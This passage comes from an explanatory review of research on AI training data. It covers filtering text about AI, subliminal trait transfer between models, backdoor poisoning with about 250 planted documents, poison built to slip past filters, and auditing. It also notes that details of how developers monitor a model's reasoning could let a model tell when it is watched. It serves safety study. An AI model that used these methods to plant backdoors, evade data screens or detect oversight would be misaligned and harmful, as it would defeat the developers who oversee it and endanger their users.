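On the covered scenarios, removing text about AI lowered the rate by 14 points and adding good examples lowered it by 36, even though the filter removed about ten times as much text as was added. Once the good examples were in the data, also filtering it lowered the rate by only five more points.

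The gain from filtering may be smaller than it looks. Some models tend to choose whichever option comes first, and because Tice and colleagues tested both orders, this tendency pushes a score towards 50%. They found that it was strongest in the unfiltered model, so part of that model's 44.7% may come from the order of the options rather than from training text about AI. They also trained only one model of each kind, at about 20,000 GPU-hours each.

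The good examples also had an advantage because they were written to match the subject of the test. When the team instead used fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, the results were much weaker. Fiction contains a lot of plot and scenery, and its situations were less like those in the questions. The drop on new scenarios shows that the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions, though both sets of questions came from writing about AI safety.

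### What survived later training

The later training was the same for every model and included about 176,000 safety examples. It cut the benefit of filtering from 14 points to 6. The model with good examples kept its low rate but did not improve further. Tice and colleagues think this is because the safety examples were mostly about misuse and toxic language, while the test was about deception and the pursuit of power.

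The model with bad examples behaved worst before the later training but better than both the unfiltered and filtered models afterwards. The 4chan data gave a similar result, and Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation, that later training can more easily suppress behavior the model has seen clearly. But when they added bad examples only in the last billion tokens before the later training, the rate rose to 73.5%, and the later training reduced it only to 42.6%. Bad examples seem much riskier near the end of pretraining, though the team could not fully explain the difference.

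Adding good examples only at the end also worked. Including 500 million tokens of them in the last billion tokens gave a rate of 9.4% after later training, about the same as adding ten times as many throughout. A developer could therefore apply the method to an existing model without repeating pretraining. The method lowered the average score on seven general tests by two to four points.

These results do not show that a well-trained model needs such documents. OLMo 2 7B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained with its own data and methods, chose the bad action only 7.7% of the time under the same instruction. Choosing between two described actions is also an easy test of conduct. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites an experiment in which safety training made a model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved on tasks where it acted as an agent. In a separate test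 by Tice and colleagues, good examples did not stop models from becoming broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of unsafe data.

### When ignorance is enough

These experiments disagree mostly because they differ in when researchers measured behavior and who was trying to change it. Filtering helps when a model continues text without further training, because its output then depends heavily on its original training data. A developer who goes on to train or steer the model needs it to recognize the behavior it should avoid, and a model trained only on harmless text may never have had to distinguish a harmful request from an ordinary one.

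The good examples in the Tice experiment often describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and rejects it. The rewritten documents in Safety Pretraining also name the harm they warn against. Both methods show the model bad conduct together with a judgment about it, which filtering can't do.

The medical experiment by Rathi and Radford seems to show the opposite, since their model learned to refuse health questions more readily after they removed medical tokens from its training data. But that model probably only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, because everything it had to refuse belonged to the removed subject. Harmful requests can't be separated from harmless ones by subject in this way. Someone planning a fraud and someone trying to avoid one may use nearly the same words, and a model has to understand the difference to refuse only the first.

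Filtering can still help with behavior that depends on particular facts. Tice and colleagues suggest removing detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, because a model could use them to infer when someone is watching. A model doesn't need those details to behave honestly, and it couldn't easily work them out from ordinary text.

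## Harmful training data that look harmless

Every filter described so far, from keyword lists to toxicity classifiers, removes data based on what is in the text. Developers who rely on these filters assume they can recognize anything in the text that would make a model misbehave. In several recent experiments, models picked up preferences or bad behavior from data that had passed strict checks for those traits.

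### A preference carried by numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through text unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the main experiment with open-weight models. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. The team fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists and asked it about its favorite animal.

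After Qwen 2.5 7B was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, the share of its answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to up to 50.4%. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the original team's filter was strict, removing 23% to 38% of the number data, and that traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning.

Training on numbers might change a model's favorite animal regardless of which teacher wrote them. To rule this out, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) trained control students on numbers from a teacher with no added preference and counted only the difference between them and the other students. To locate the signal, the paper also replaced every number in the training answers for small Pythia models with a random draw that matched only how often the teacher used each number. Between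 40% and 92% of the effect remained. Earlier teams had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in larger chat models, so order seems to matter more in those models. In both cases, a filter that checks each list separately has nothing to find.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the fact that both models start from the same weights. Suppose that giving the teacher its trait changes those weights by a small amount Δ. Its output on a number prompt then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each weight affects the output. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The dot product of this change with Δ shows whether the student moves towards the teacher:

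Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any prompt can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's. For example, a model might have two weights, a and b, where the numbers it generates depend on a + 0.5b and its preference for wolves depends only on b. If the teacher's b has increased, its numbers shift, and a student that learns to match them raises both a and b, which strengthens its own preference for wolves.

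In a student with different starting weights, the same numbers would depend on other combinations of weights, and learning to match them could either increase or decrease its liking for wolves. Even when the starting weights are the same, the formula covers only the overall direction of a small step and doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer.

Most of Cloud and colleagues' attempts to transfer traits between different models failed. Tang and colleagues looked for weaker effects by training many students from the Pythia family (160 million parameters) and the OLMo family (about 1 billion). The table shows how many students favored the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and the median gain among those students in percentage points. "Different data" means a different training order for Pythia and a different corpus for OLMo.

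| Teacher and student | Pythia, share of students | Pythia, gain | OLMo, share of students | OLMo, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same starting weights, different data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different starting weights, same data | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

A teacher can therefore pass on a preference through numbers to a student that started from different weights, but the effect is much weaker. This limit may not hold for other kinds of training. When students learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities instead of its text, pairs of identical models had no consistent advantage, and a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Screening the text helps little with this kind of training, because the teacher gives the word "bear" a higher probability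 even in passages that never mention bears.

### How easily it happens

Subliminal learning is fragile in many settings. Nief and colleagues found it when they fine-tuned models with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small addition to the model and leaving the original weights unchanged, but not when they trained all the weights. The effect also nearly disappeared, falling from 50.4% to 12.9%, when they tested the wolf-loving student without the standard opening instruction used in its training. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the original setup worked clearly in only one of four models and failed for a more complex belief, that AI is superior to humans.

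In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) also typically saw no effect when they trained all the weights, but they could produce a strong effect by penalizing large changes to the model. Using more data also strengthened the effect. Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA is not essential. All of these results come from fine-tuning, and most concern favorite animals.

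### Contamination without an attacker

Developers often fine-tune models on text written by other models, so an unwanted trait could pass from one model to another by accident. Traits can pass through prose as well as through lists of numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a model's preference for an animal passed to another model through faithful paraphrases of ordinary writing, though the effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested.

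*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) tested whether deleting harmful actions from synthetic records of AI agents at work prevents misalignment in a model trained on them. When the model writing the records had been instructed to include harmful actions, the second model still became misaligned after those actions were deleted. Without that instruction, how misaligned the second model became depended on which model had written the records.

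Some claims about harmless data rest on small effects. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports that models fine-tuned on unusual but harmless tastes gave misaligned answers 5.9% and 4.5% of the time. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, measured rates of 4.3% and 5.0% under two instructions in a model they hadn't fine-tuned. The two papers used different models and judges, but most of a 5% rate may be present without the fine-tuning.

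There is less evidence about accidental harm from pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* argues that a model can generalize from safe data to unsafe behavior. Its experiments used a model with 135 million parameters and an invented world in which the researchers defined what was safe, whereas web text has no such clear definition.

### 250 planted documents

An attacker can also plant documents on the web, hoping that a developer will train on them. Researchers call this data poisoning. The usual aim is a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Most researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would be impractical for a large model.

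Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. At every model size, 250 were enough to plant a backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The larger models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, but this did not protect them.

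This changes what a filter's recall means. If a filter catches a share r of the planted documents, the number an attacker must plant for 250 to survive is

N = 250 / (1 − r)

If a filter catches 95% of poisoned documents, an attacker has to plant 5,000 for 250 to get through. If it catches 99%, the attacker has to plant 25,000. In a corpus of 9.7 billion documents, the size of Olmo 3's after deduplication, 5,000 is about one in two million. Removing 95% of the poisoned documents may leave the backdoor fully effective, whereas removing the same share of documents on a hazardous subject leaves the model with much less to learn from.

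The formula uses an average recall, but planted documents tend to resemble one another, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. Those in this experiment would have been easy to catch because they contained hundreds of random tokens in a row. The models also trained on at most 260 billion tokens, so the count of 250 may not hold for commercial models, which train on trillions.

The planted behaviors were mild. In response to the trigger, the model produced gibberish. In a further experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and trained it to switch from English to German after the trigger. They chose these behaviors partly because they could measure them without fine-tuning the model first. More training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, but they didn't test whether either backdoor would survive the safety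 training that commercial models receive.

The researchers also used fine-tuning to plant a more serious backdoor, which made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even as the team increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But an attacker would need access to a developer's fine-tuning data, which is harder to tamper with than the public web.

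### Poison that passes inspection

Other teams have deliberately made fine-tuning data that a filter can't recognize. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) hid a liking for a person, country or religion in ordinary-looking questions and answers. Fine-tuning on data generated by Google's Gemma 3 also changed OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so the attack does not require the two models to share a starting point. The team then used another model as a filter. Even with a full description of the attack and its target, it flagged at most 5.8% of the examples, all of which were poisoned.

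In one test, GPT-4.1 named Ronald Reagan as its favorite in 80% of answers after the team removed a random tenth of the data. The figure was 64% after the fully informed model filtered the data, and 60% after another model reworded every answer.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested a screen similar to those that Anthropic uses on its own training data. They had a Claude model practice writing data that would pass the screen and still make a small research model misaligned. It succeeded after enough attempts. The test deliberately favored the attacker, since a real one would rarely have the developer's screen to practice on. Anthropic also has other defenses, and it never deployed the misaligned models. Still, a screen that works on ordinary bad data may fail against an attacker who can check what it misses.

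### When clean data strengthen the poison

Adding clean data weakens some kinds of poison that a filter has missed more than others. It weakened the hidden preferences that Draganov and colleagues planted, which depended on the share of poisoned examples and not on their number. Souly and colleagues found that it made little difference to backdoors, probably because clean text contradicts a preference that shows up everywhere but contains few examples of a backdoor's trigger, so the model learns little about the trigger from it.

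Clarke and colleagues found cases in which poisoned examples had little or no effect alone, but the model learned a hidden trigger once the team added similar clean examples. In an experiment with a harmless trait, answering in German, the rate of German answers to prompts containing the trigger rose from 0% to 72%. In an experiment on misalignment, the rate of bad answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% on prompts with the trigger and stayed near its original level on prompts without it.

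According to Clarke and colleagues, the poisoned examples alone don't show the model which of their features goes with the behavior. Clean examples without the trigger provide a contrast, so the model links the behavior to the trigger. A developer therefore can't always confirm that a batch of data is harmless by checking only that batch. The team used two small language models and datasets built for the study, and did not test pretraining.

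### Tracing where data came from

The origin of a text may reveal a risk that the text itself does not show. In the experiment with synthetic agent records, the identity of the model that wrote the data predicted misalignment where the visible actions did not. Tang and colleagues' results also suggest keeping a suspect model's text out of the training data for other models built on the same base. This evidence is indirect because it shows that origin matters, but not that checking origins would stop an attack.

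Records of where data came from are most useful for fine-tuning data, which come from a limited number of contractors and models. On the web, text from a reputable site can still be poisoned. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison 0.27% of a common pretraining corpus, about 1,700 times the share that was enough to compromise their largest models.

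### Trying the data on a small model

A developer can also train a small model on the data and see how it behaves. This can reveal effects that no one reading the data would predict, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the data are safe. Tang and colleagues found that some models pass on a preference well but acquire one poorly, so a test model may miss what another would learn. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues found in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that larger models are generally more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning data.

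Training a test model on a small sample of the data can also miss a backdoor. If a corpus contains 250 poisoned documents, a random twentieth of it will include only about 12 of them, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor. The test model would therefore look clean even though a model trained on the whole corpus would have a backdoor.

Some newer methods estimate the effect of data without a complete test run. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) computes how each example would change the model's weights, because examples with nothing visible in common can push a model in the same direction. Processing 939,343 examples took about an hour on eight GPUs. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) has models predict whether a dataset will cause misalignment, then removes examples based on those predictions. It tests this filter on UltraChat, a collection of conversations that already passes OpenAI's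 filter for fine-tuning data. For three of four models, the new filter led to less added misalignment than any other filter compared, and for the fourth it tied with an ordinary classifier.

### Auditing the finished model

An audit tests the trained model's behavior, so it doesn't depend on finding the cause in the data. Draganov and colleagues asked their models directly about what they liked, and had another model judge whether something was wrong. This method flagged models with a constant hidden preference in 100% of tests, but it also flagged a clean model in 30%. Petri, an automated auditing tool, hardly distinguished these models from the clean one. Direct questioning did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

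An auditor may not need the exact trigger to expose hidden misbehavior. In the misalignment experiment by Clarke and colleagues, an instruction that resembled the trigger raised the rate of bad answers to about 10%, compared with 5% in the original model. But the German backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in pretraining mostly stayed inactive when they tried similar phrases, so an auditor guessing at likely triggers could easily miss it.

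Draganov and colleagues also recommend examining the model's internals, for example by comparing its activations before and after fine-tuning. This might reveal a change that doesn't show up in the model's answers, but a model poisoned throughout pretraining has no clean earlier version to compare it with.
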